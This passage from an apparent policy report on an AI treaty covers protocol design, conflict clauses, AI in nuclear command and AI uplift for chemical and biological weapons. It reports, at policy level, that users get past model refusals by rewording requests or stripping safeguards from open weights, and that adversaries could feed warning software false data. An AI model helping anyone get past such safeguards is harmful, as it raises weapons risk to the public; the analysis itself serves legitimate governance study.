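Dates of entry into force make the contrast look greater than it was. The ozone convention took three and a half years to get enough ratifications, so the Montreal Protocol was able to enter into force soon after it. Negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but it took more than seven years to get enough ratifications. The Paris Agreement and the Nagoya Protocol each followed an earlier agreement under the same convention, so their figures are weak evidence of how long a first protocol takes.

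Even counting only the time between adopting the main treaty and adopting its first protocol, the process took between two and a half and seven and a half years, which is slow for AI. The ozone negotiators also had an advantage that AI negotiators would lack, because the few companies that made most of the harmful chemicals could develop substitutes to sell instead. A few companies also build the most capable AI models, but an army that gave up faster targeting could not buy a substitute for it.

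The CCW is probably the best evidence for the hybrid, because the rules that states wrote at the start took effect with the main treaty. United Nations treaty records show that the convention entered into force on 2 December 1983 together with Protocols I, II and III, which negotiators had written alongside it. The protocol on blinding lasers did not take effect until 1998, and the one on explosive remnants until 2006. The parties have added no protocols since. The original rules may also have been the easiest to agree on.

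Villalobos and Maas report a more pessimistic argument from the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück. In her view, the need for a framework convention is already a sign of deadlock, and the same deadlock will slow the protocols.

A fixed timetable might help, but a duty to negotiate doesn't oblige states to agree. The NPT has required its parties to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament since 1970. The UN Secretary-General wanted states to conclude a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. In November 2026 the CCW's parties instead gave an expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

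States have met a deadline of this kind when they already wanted the result. In February 2007 a group of governments meeting in Oslo committed to concluding a ban on cluster munitions by 2008, according to the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008). They finished on time, working outside the CCW, but the United States, Russia and China did not join the ban. States could probably conclude protocols to an AI treaty quickly in the same way, but without some of the states whose systems matter most.

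### One treaty or several

Covering WMD, biotechnology and warfare under one main treaty has practical benefits over writing three unrelated treaties. If a biological treaty and a military one defined an AI system differently, a developer could fall under one and not the other merely because of the wording. A single secretariat could employ one group of specialists who understand how the models work, whereas three small secretariats would compete for them. States could also trade concessions across fields. A country with a biotechnology industry but no advanced weapons might accept checks on its companies in return for limits on its neighbours' autonomous drones.

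The same link between fields also lets any participant block work in one field over a dispute in another. The CCW's review conference of November 2026 is an example. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and that the convention works by consensus among all 128 parties. The chair had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. According to Anews, procedural disagreements also stopped the conference from reviewing how states were implementing the convention. As a result, existing rules such as those on mines and incendiary weapons went unreviewed.

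States had also prevented substantial debate at earlier meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, according to the *CCW Report* (2025) from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. The group thought this helped explain why the parties had trouble finding anyone to chair the 2026 conference.

Wide membership also tends to weaken the text. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations in Geneva refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the new mandate, so the parties settled on "develop". A group of willing states would not have needed that compromise.

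Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* argues that arms control, human rights and economic development each need their own institutions. It cites a non-binding General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, which five states, including India and Russia, voted against and eight, including China, abstained on. Nabil argues that agreement on vaguer AI risks would be even harder. Support for rules on autonomous weapons has grown since then. In October 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross counted 163 states that backed a call to negotiate them, but major arms producers still object.

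Nabil mainly argues against a single global agency, which a single treaty does not require. A main treaty could, for example, leave chemical matters to the OPCW and create a new body only for biology. His advice to begin with civilian uses of AI, where governments disagree less, is harder to reconcile with this treaty, because two of its three fields concern weapons.

The existing treaties also have different members. India belongs to the BWC, the CWC and the CCW but not the NPT. Israel belongs to the CCW but not the CWC or the NPT. Iran and Indonesia belong to both the CWC and the NPT but are absent from UNODA's list of CCW parties. A new main treaty could include all of these states, but they would join with different existing obligations and would disagree about which ones the treaty should take for granted.

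It seems worth giving the protocols a shared main text but not a shared veto. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want protocols to proceed at different speeds, but this only works if each has its own negotiation and a voting rule that lets it finish without the others. The CCW's text partly allows for this, since under Article 8 a majority of at least 18 parties can call a conference on a new protocol. The requirement that everyone then agree comes from how the parties run their meetings.

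### Which treaty prevails

A treaty on AI in all three fields would overlap with the BWC, the CWC and the NPT. Its drafters would need a conflict clause stating which treaty prevails when a state cannot obey both. If the treaty had no such clause, the default rules in Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which cover treaties on the same subject, would apply. Under those rules, the later treaty prevails between two states that belong to both, wherever the two treaties are incompatible. If one of the states belongs to only one of the treaties, the treaty they share governs.

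If careless drafting in the new treaty let licensed laboratories keep larger stocks of AI-designed toxins than the CWC allows, the looser rule would appear to prevail between members of both treaties. The CWC would still apply towards its parties outside the new treaty, so the same stock could be lawful towards one country and unlawful towards another. The looser rule might itself be illegal, because Article 41 of the Vienna Convention forbids a group of parties to modify a treaty among themselves in a way that defeats its purpose. It would be better to draft the new treaty so that this dispute doesn't arise.

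Article 30 also lets drafters choose a different order of priority. If a treaty provides that it is subject to an older one, the older one prevails. Article 2 of the CCW is a short clause of this kind, under which nothing in the convention or its protocols may be read as "detracting from other obligations" under international humanitarian law. An AI treaty could use the same wording for the BWC, the CWC and the NPT.

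The formula would still allow the new treaty to be stricter. The CWC permits a state to hold small amounts of a toxin for protective research but does not require it to. A government could therefore comply with both the CWC and a new rule requiring a licence for such research, so the two would not conflict.

Drafters would need to take more care with the older treaties' promises of peaceful cooperation. Article X of the BWC commits parties to the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and information for peaceful purposes, and Article XI of the CWC has a similar aim for chemistry. A government that could not get a foreign biological AI model might argue that the new treaty's export limits conflict with Article X, and that the conflict clause gives Article X priority. Drafters could reduce this risk by specifying that only the older treaties' weapons bans prevail over the new treaty.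 They could also state that the parties consider safety rules on AI models consistent with their duties of exchange.

A protocol on nuclear command and control would need every nuclear-armed state to join, including India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, but the NPT recognises only five nuclear-weapon states. The protocol could apply to any party that has nuclear weapons and state that joining does not change a party's status under the NPT.

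A conflict clause preserves states' existing obligations but cannot create new ones. Israel has signed but not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and joining the new treaty would not change that. To bind Israel to a ban on AI-assisted chemical weapons, the drafters would have to write the ban into the new treaty itself.

### One model in a defence laboratory

A hypothetical case illustrates what a single treaty could change. A defence laboratory licenses a general-purpose AI model and runs one copy on its own servers. Its biologists use the model to design proteins that might serve as an antidote to a toxin. Military analysts use the same copy to compare drone images and recommend targets. The laboratory's country is a party to the BWC, the CWC and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

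At present, the laboratory's duties depend on how the model is used, and neither the weapons conventions nor humanitarian law covers the model itself. The antidote research passes the purpose test in the BWC and the CWC if the stock of toxin is small enough. Humanitarian law governs any strike based on the analysts' recommendations, and Article 36 may require a review of the targeting software.

States might instead adopt two separate treaties, one on biological AI and one on military AI. The first would require safety tests and protected weights for any model that can design proteins, and the second would require tests of targeting software. A defence laboratory that used one model for both purposes would have to report to two bodies, which would be a nuisance but not dangerous. A gap between the treaties would be more serious. If the biological treaty exempted defence facilities because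 its negotiators expected the military treaty to cover them, and the military treaty covered only targeting software, neither treaty would apply to the laboratory's protein design work.

Updates could also cause problems. If the biologists trained the model further on toxin data, they would report the change under the biological treaty. The same change could make the model worse at telling an ambulance from an army truck, but the military body might never hear of it.

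Under a single treaty, the main text could require the laboratory to test the model, protect its weights and report any retraining. The protocols would then add rules for each use:

| | Existing law | Two separate new treaties | Main treaty with protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design | Purpose test in the BWC and CWC | Purpose test, plus safety tests unless defence laboratories are exempt | Purpose test, plus the biotechnology protocol if the state has accepted it |
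| Target analysis | Law of armed conflict; possibly a weapons review | The same, plus tests of targeting software | The same, plus the warfare protocol if the state has accepted it |
| Model weights | No treaty duty | Protection under the biological treaty, with the same possible exemption | Protection under the main treaty |
| Retraining | No treaty duty to report | Separate reports, possibly to only one body | One report that reaches the bodies for both uses |

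This advantage depends on putting the duties that cover the model in the main treaty. If they were in the biotechnology protocol, a state that declined the protocol would have no duties concerning the model's weights, and the single treaty would leave much the same gap as two separate treaties. In the main treaty, the duties would bind every party, but some governments might refuse to join a treaty that gave outsiders any say over a model used for targeting.

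The shared server would also make inspections harder, since an inspector checking the protein work would be close to secret targeting data. The laboratory could run a second copy of the model for its analysts at little cost. The main treaty should therefore cover every copy, or the laboratory could avoid its duties by moving the targeting work to an undeclared copy.

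## Rules for AI in nuclear and chemical weapons

A protocol on weapons of mass destruction would have to deal with two problems. The first is that the nine states with nuclear weapons may use AI in the systems that warn of an attack and prepare a response. Rules on this would have to bind governments that keep those systems secret. The second is that a state or group without nuclear or chemical weapons might use AI to get them. Preventing that would require rules for companies and laboratories in nearly every country, even though almost all of these organizations have no interest in weapons.

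### From warning to launch

A nuclear-armed state under attack would go through several steps within minutes. Satellites and radars detect signs of missiles, analysts interpret them, and officers brief the leader on possible responses. If the leader gives an order, crews carry it out.

American nuclear forces already use AI for some of their analysis. Their commander told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American campaign group, expects this trend to make nuclear war more likely.

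Early-warning software can pick a faint signal out of noise and combine readings from many sensors. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), which grew out of three years of talks among experts from the five NPT-recognised nuclear powers, treats threat detection as AI's main function in nuclear command. The obvious danger is a false alarm. Nobody has fought a nuclear war since 1945, so developers have little real data to train the software on, and an event unlike anything in that data may produce results that nobody can explain. An enemy could also feed the software false data.

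At the analysis stage, AI can merge intelligence from many sources into one picture of events. Kimball cites Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, on the risk that such a picture gives leaders "false confidence". A neat display may hide an error in one of its sources. The Pentagon also plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. An adversary that hacked what it thought was a conventional network could then appear to be targeting the nuclear arsenal.

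When officers advise the leader, an algorithm could supply the list of possible strikes. People under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. The list also narrows the leader's choices, since a leader with a few minutes to choose is unlikely to think of an option the software left out.

A fault or an intruder could send a launch order that no human gave. Kimball adds that badly configured software for conventional operations might accidentally set off a nuclear weapon in a merged system.

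AI outside the nuclear command system could also make a nuclear crisis worse. China keeps many of its missiles on mobile launchers and relies on other states not knowing where they are. The Future of Life Institute warns that if China came to believe American AI could find them all, it might fire earlier in a crisis or build a larger arsenal. Rules about AI in nuclear command would not prevent this, because the software that finds the launchers belongs to ordinary military intelligence.

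Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to think. If software does ten minutes of work in two, the leader gains eight minutes. But this helps only if governments use the time that way. If both sides use the speed to react sooner, neither gains anything.

### A narrow ban or a wide one

The narrowest rule would forbid states from letting AI decide whether to launch a weapon. Governments could easily accept it, since none openly wants software to make that decision. But the rule would not cover AI used for warning, analysis or advice, so a leader who ordered a strike because of an AI system's false alarm would still be complying with it.

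A wide ban would keep AI out of the earlier steps as well. States would avoid the errors that AI adds but lose any improvement in detection, and the United States would have to remove software that its commander calls integral. The ban would also need a definition of AI. Bajema and Zarka point out that programmers have spent decades building more intelligence into computers, including those used for WMD, and that people no longer call the older results AI. The wording of one clause might determine whether radar software from the 1980s is legal. Whatever the definition, other states would have trouble checking compliance, because satellites can't photograph algorithms the way they can missile silos.

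Allowing AI in warning and advice under certain conditions would be more practical. The Future of Life Institute wants states to put an air gap between the launch command and the systems for warning and decision support, so that no electronic link connects them and a person has to carry any message across. It also wants states to check the AI's reports against a second source of information. Kimball supports the air gap and would also ban the use of AI to choose targets, either in advance for war plans or during a nuclear war.

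These conditions seem better than a broad ban because they apply to particular connections and tasks. An engineer can check whether a cable links two systems without deciding what counts as AI. The conditions would not stop a bad warning from reaching the leader, but they would make it harder for one faulty program to turn a sensor reading into a launch.

### What human control guarantees

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less from a submarine near the coast. Detection and briefing use up much of that time, so a president might have ten minutes or less to decide. Suppose one program identifies the missiles, a second estimates where they will land, and a third recommends a response. The president sees a summary on one screen and approves the recommendation. This satisfies the narrow ban because a human made the decision, but the president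 had no way to check whether the missiles existed.

Human control in this case guarantees only a veto, which the president has no particular reason to use. The Future of Life Institute similarly argues that the officials who brief a leader would rely on AI to gather their material quickly, so an error could pass through several people unnoticed.

The response to the best-known false alarm is an example of more useful control. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He was right, and the satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

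Petrov's job was to judge the warning, and he had no authority to launch anything, so a state could replace him with software and still comply with a ban on AI making the launch decision. To preserve this human check, a rule would have to require a person at the warning stage who has access to evidence independent of the warning software and is allowed to contradict that software.

It would also have to give that person time, which depends mostly on how states plan to fight. Some keep the option of launching on warning, which means firing their own missiles before the incoming ones land. A state prepared to wait for confirmed explosions would give its officers and software much more time to assess a warning. But a government that fears losing most of its missiles in a first strike will not easily agree to wait. That fear predates AI, and a protocol on AI alone would not remove it.

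### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to their governments' accounts of the meeting, the two leaders also wanted to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. This affirmation covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither government promised anything about warning systems, inspections or reports.

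In a 2022 working paper, the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" could cover an officer in Petrov's position. However, the three governments have not specified which actions they consider critical, so each can decide for itself whether its warning software allows enough human involvement.

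Other nuclear powers have made looser promises. Kimball quotes a Russian report of May 2026 in which Moscow said that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The United States repeated its own promise after a change of president, saying in 2026 that a human would stay "in the loop" in all cases. An earlier draft of the American political declaration on military AI contained the wording about informing and executing decisions, but the published version does not.

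### The General Assembly's resolution

Mexico led an attempt to turn these separate promises into a common standard. This produced the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to tell relevant international forums how they put the policies into practice.

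The Assembly's wording is broader than the American and Chinese statement because it covers the whole command system, not just the final decision. It does not ban the use of AI for warning or advice. It is also not binding, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, even when they use the word "demands".

The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of these have nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear weapon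 state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which did not vote against it, must have abstained.

In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objected that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of the use of artificial intelligence applications" and repeated the three governments' promise of human control. The objection has some merit, because the only benefits that the Assembly mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification, and it does not acknowledge that AI might prevent a false alarm. Japan abstained for a similar reason, and even Switzerland, which voted in favour, wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

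But the lack of a paragraph on benefits hardly explains why the three governments voted against a text so close to what they already promise. They may have cared more about who would judge them. Their existing promises leave each government to interpret its own words, whereas the resolution asks them to describe their safeguards to others and work out common understandings. The United States openly made a similar objection to a separate resolution on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation saw that text as a step towards "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier.

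Some supporters thought the text was too weak. According to an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition and that the nuclear powers had rejected the result anyway. Switzerland complained that the drafters had not worked out what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular. That criticism seems right, and a treaty that copied the phrase "human control" would have the same gap.

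The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session, where India made its statement on human decisions. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an earlier paper from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes the 2025 resolution as a careful move towards lower risk, but limited by rivalry between the major powers and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

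### The Rome Declaration

In July 2026 a conference at the Vatican called for a treaty in *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), better known as the Rome Declaration. The more than 200 participants included Nobel Prize winners, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

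The participants state that the final decision to launch should "never be made by an automated system". They also ask for an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that meaningful human control remains. The ban on automated launch decisions is clear enough to put in a treaty, but the ban on reckless integration depends on a word the declaration does not define. Every nuclear-armed government would describe its own use of AI as careful, and other parties would have little basis in the treaty for disputing that.

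The declaration's more concrete parts call for nuclear-armed states to review how easily someone could take control of their forces through AI, and to prevent cyber operations against nuclear command systems. They also ask these states to lower alert levels, extend decision time and move away from launching on warning. These last three changes would do more than most rules about software to help a leader who has ten minutes to decide whether to launch.

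Nobody at the conference could commit a government to any of this. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, who considered the declaration "a useful starting point" whose value would depend on governments turning it into rules. A joint political declaration by the five recognised nuclear powers might be a smaller, easier step. The Future of Life Institute proposes one and thinks it is achievable because the five have already made such statements alone or in small groups. It also warns that the five governments distrust each other and lack internal clarity about how they might use AI in nuclear command. That lack of clarity makes limits hard to negotiate.

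### Using AI to acquire a weapon

A group that wants a nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and no AI model can supply either. AI might help a state that already has enrichment plants run them better, or help make specialised parts with a 3D printer. Bajema and Zarka sum up the nuclear outlook as "efficiency, not accessibility". Physical controls on nuclear material therefore remain the main barrier, and a rule about chatbots would add fairly little.

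According to the same study, AI can directly assist only with steps where someone has digitized the relevant knowledge or automated the work, because a model learns from data. Much of what a weapons builder needs is secret, or is a manual skill that nobody has fully written down. Bajema and Zarka also ask why an attacker would use AI at all, and stress that greater ability does not by itself create an intention to attack. They looked only five to ten years ahead and relied heavily on expert opinion because there were few real cases to study.

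Software can contribute more to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones. The usual example is still the VX experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which Fabio Urbina and colleagues published in 2022. Their model proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, but speed matters much less after the first few plausible candidates, since nobody could make and test thousands of nerve agents.

When an AI model identifies a molecule as toxic, that is only a prediction, and the molecule may never have existed. The prediction may be wrong, particularly if the molecule is unlike those the model learned from. Someone would then have to find a workable way to make it, obtain ingredients that suppliers may refuse to sell, and survive the work. The product would have to last long enough to be useful and reach its victims in a harmful dose. A molecule can fail at any of these points, however toxic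 it was predicted to be.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, trained chemists and its own chemical plant. It used sarin, a nerve agent whose effects scientists had known for decades. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground killed just over a dozen people and injured thousands, a terrible toll but far lower than the cult's resources might suggest. A list of new molecules would not have solved the cult's main problems, which lay in the physical steps.

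New designs would probably be more useful to a government than to an amateur. A state with experienced chemists can already make the known agents, so it might value a new one that an enemy's detectors and antidotes were not designed for. An amateur would gain more from an AI system that explained why an attempt had failed, but Urbina and colleagues did not test that kind of help. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the added ability to do harm that a person gains from AI, and they have studied it mainly in biology.

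The OPCW's expert group was more worried in 2026 than Bajema and Zarka had been in 2025, but the two findings are compatible. The group warned about AI lowering the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals, whereas Bajema and Zarka based much of their assessment on the steps after design. AI may have made design much easier while leaving most of the later barriers in place. There is more reason to trust those later barriers for now, though laboratory automation could weaken them too.

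A protocol should cover suppliers as well as AI developers. If it only required developers to filter dangerous requests, an attacker could use a model without filters. A supplier that checks who is buying certain ingredients may catch that attacker whichever model they used, if any. Governments have some experience with such controls from CWC inspections.

### Duties that a protocol could contain

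In the table, "accepted" means states that would have to carry out the duty have already promised to. The promises on AI in nuclear command are political, while the bans on acquiring weapons are binding law.

| Duty | Status | Who has accepted or proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A human makes any decision to use nuclear weapons | Accepted by some states (political) | Britain, China, France, India and the United States; Russia in vaguer terms |
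| Humans control the actions that inform that decision | Accepted by some states (political) | Britain, France and the United States |
| Nuclear-armed states publish their policy on AI in nuclear command | Only proposed | UN General Assembly; Russia and the United States have published brief statements |
| An air gap separates warning and advice software from launch systems | Only proposed | Kimball; Future of Life Institute |
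| Officers compare an AI warning with a separate source | Only proposed | Future of Life Institute |
| AI does not choose nuclear targets | Only proposed | Kimball |
| States do not attack each other's nuclear command systems with cyber operations | Only proposed | Future of Life Institute; Global Nobel Laureates Assembly |
| Nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of experts | Only proposed | Kimball |
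| States set up a channel for urgent messages when AI in nuclear command malfunctions | Only proposed | Future of Life Institute |
| States without nuclear weapons do not acquire them, with or without AI | Accepted by some states (binding) | Non-nuclear parties to the NPT |
| States do not develop chemical weapons, with or without AI | Accepted by some states (binding) | Parties to the CWC |
| Developers test chemistry models before release and check their users | Only proposed as a treaty duty | Measures discussed by the OPCW's expert group |

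The rule on nuclear launch decisions is the obvious one to make binding first. Negotiators should write it as a ban on letting AI start or authorise a launch, with a separate duty to have a human judge whether a warning of attack is real. If they used the term "human control" for both, a state could claim to have met that duty because its president signs the launch order, even if AI alone had assessed the warning.

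The duties on nuclear command and those on acquisition should probably be in different protocols, because they need different conditions for entry into force. A protocol on launch decisions might reasonably take effect only once all the main nuclear powers have joined, whereas rules for chemistry models and suppliers do some good with each country that adopts them.

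## Rules for AI in biotechnology

Biological weapons need no ingredient as scarce as the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb. Microbes reproduce, most of the equipment is standard in laboratories, and companies sell made-to-order DNA by mail. Lack of knowledge and skill is therefore a larger part of what stops people from making these weapons, so help from AI could matter more here than in the nuclear field. Biology is also where AI may save the most lives, and a biotechnology protocol that restricts too much could prevent some of that benefit.

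### What chatbots and biological models contribute

General chatbots run on large language models and work mostly with text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Candace S.Y., 2026) describes how these chatbots retrieve and combine scientific information and help plan experiments. Biological AI models take in and produce DNA or protein sequences. They can predict what a change to a gene will do, improve an existing protein or generate a new one.

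Roughly speaking, a chatbot can give a beginner knowledge that experts already have, while a biological model can give an expert a new design. A beginner would get little from a biological model, because it takes training to ask it a sensible question and use the answer. This difference is shrinking because some AI agents can coordinate multi-step research tasks and automated laboratories can do part of the work.

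Most of the abilities that cause concern also make these models useful. One example is the AI-designed viruses from the Arc Institute and Stanford, which infect only bacteria. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the team's paper in *Science* reports that a mixture of them quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus. A model that can design such viruses has part of what it would need to design a harmful one. Vaccine designers and attackers would also both want to know how a virus might change to escape immunity.

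Chatbots raise the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes using GPT-5 to improve the efficiency of molecular cloning, a standard way of copying and joining DNA. Drug researchers use cloning all the time, and a ban on helping with it would hurt them far more than terrorists.

### The evidence on uplift

The best evidence on whether chatbots help beginners comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous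 requests. Neither group received any training beyond safety. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks involved a harmless virus used in gene therapy.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

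So few people finished that the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about two times in three. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

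Most people who follow the subject had expected more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. According to Hong and colleagues, they predicted on average that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations that analysed the participants' chats, found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The result may therefore not hold for newer models, which may well give better advice even though they don't improve a beginner's manual skills.

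The trial also left out some of what a real attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one process. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, provided part of the funding and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

Tests on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The study had only 57 participants, who knew which group they were in, and a few found test questions posted online, but these weaknesses probably don't explain a fourfold difference. On one widely used test of virology troubleshooting, leading experts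 averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models on their own between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

The two studies used models of about the same age, so their results probably differ mainly because the tasks were different. Answering a difficult question about an experiment is evidently much easier than carrying it out. By late 2026 those models were more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer ones.

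### What developers have concluded

The Hindustan Times feature reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In it, Anthropic treated the models as having reached a lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but judged that they had not reached a higher one, which concerns novel weapons.

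Anthropic made both judgements about its own products, using its own thresholds. These judgements don't contradict the trial by Hong and colleagues, which measured the average benefit to beginners. A developer deciding on safeguards also has to consider the most capable users, and may act on a danger simply because it can't rule it out. Anthropic has also reported that biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with AI than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI helps such people in a laboratory.

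In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This finding also concerns written instructions.

A protocol should probably not rely on any one of these figures. It could instead require and fund a repeat of the laboratory trial for each new generation of models, with more participants, including some who already have a year or two of training.

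### Developers' tests and safeguards

The company that trains a model is the obvious choice to test it before release, filter dangerous requests and vet users who want its riskier functions. The European Union's AI Act requires similar measures for the most capable general-purpose models. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk of models helping people make biological weapons. Elsewhere, safeguards are mostly company policy. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) lists several, including Google DeepMind's formal risk thresholds and Anthropic's real-time filters. It also reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests.

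A refusal rate measured by the developer is weak evidence that safeguards work, because a user can reword a refused request and try again. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the safeguards in place at the time. Users can also remove a model's safeguards if the developer releases its weights openly.

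Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to support medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports £100 million of public money for the lab and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. These commitments give the lab good access to the companies' models, but a treaty body that ruled on their products should not get most of its budget from them.

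### Access to hazardous data

Developers choose the data that a biological AI model learns from. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, excludes viruses that infect people, other animals or plants. A protocol could go further and impose duties on the institutions that hold such data. They might keep most genomes public but let only approved researchers see the results of experiments that link particular changes in a pathogen to greater danger.

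Limits on training models with pathogen data are the least developed of the possible controls, and no government appears to have a general rule on who may do it. Much of the data has been public for decades, and nobody can recall the copies. If a developer leaves the data out of a model's training, a user who has both the data and the model's weights can add it through further training. Tight rules would also do harm in an epidemic, when laboratories need to share new genomes within days. Restrictions make most sense for new results of a few especially dangerous kinds.

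### Screening DNA orders

A design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it, and for most people that means buying synthetic DNA. The duty to check orders would fall on DNA suppliers and on the makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory. In a typical check, the supplier compares an order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, it looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Companies began moving towards such checks after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

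On 5 November 2026 the United States replaced its earlier framework with a stricter policy on DNA screening, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and synthesisers from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that a federal standards institute has verified. They must also check customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesisers must block any job that verified software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

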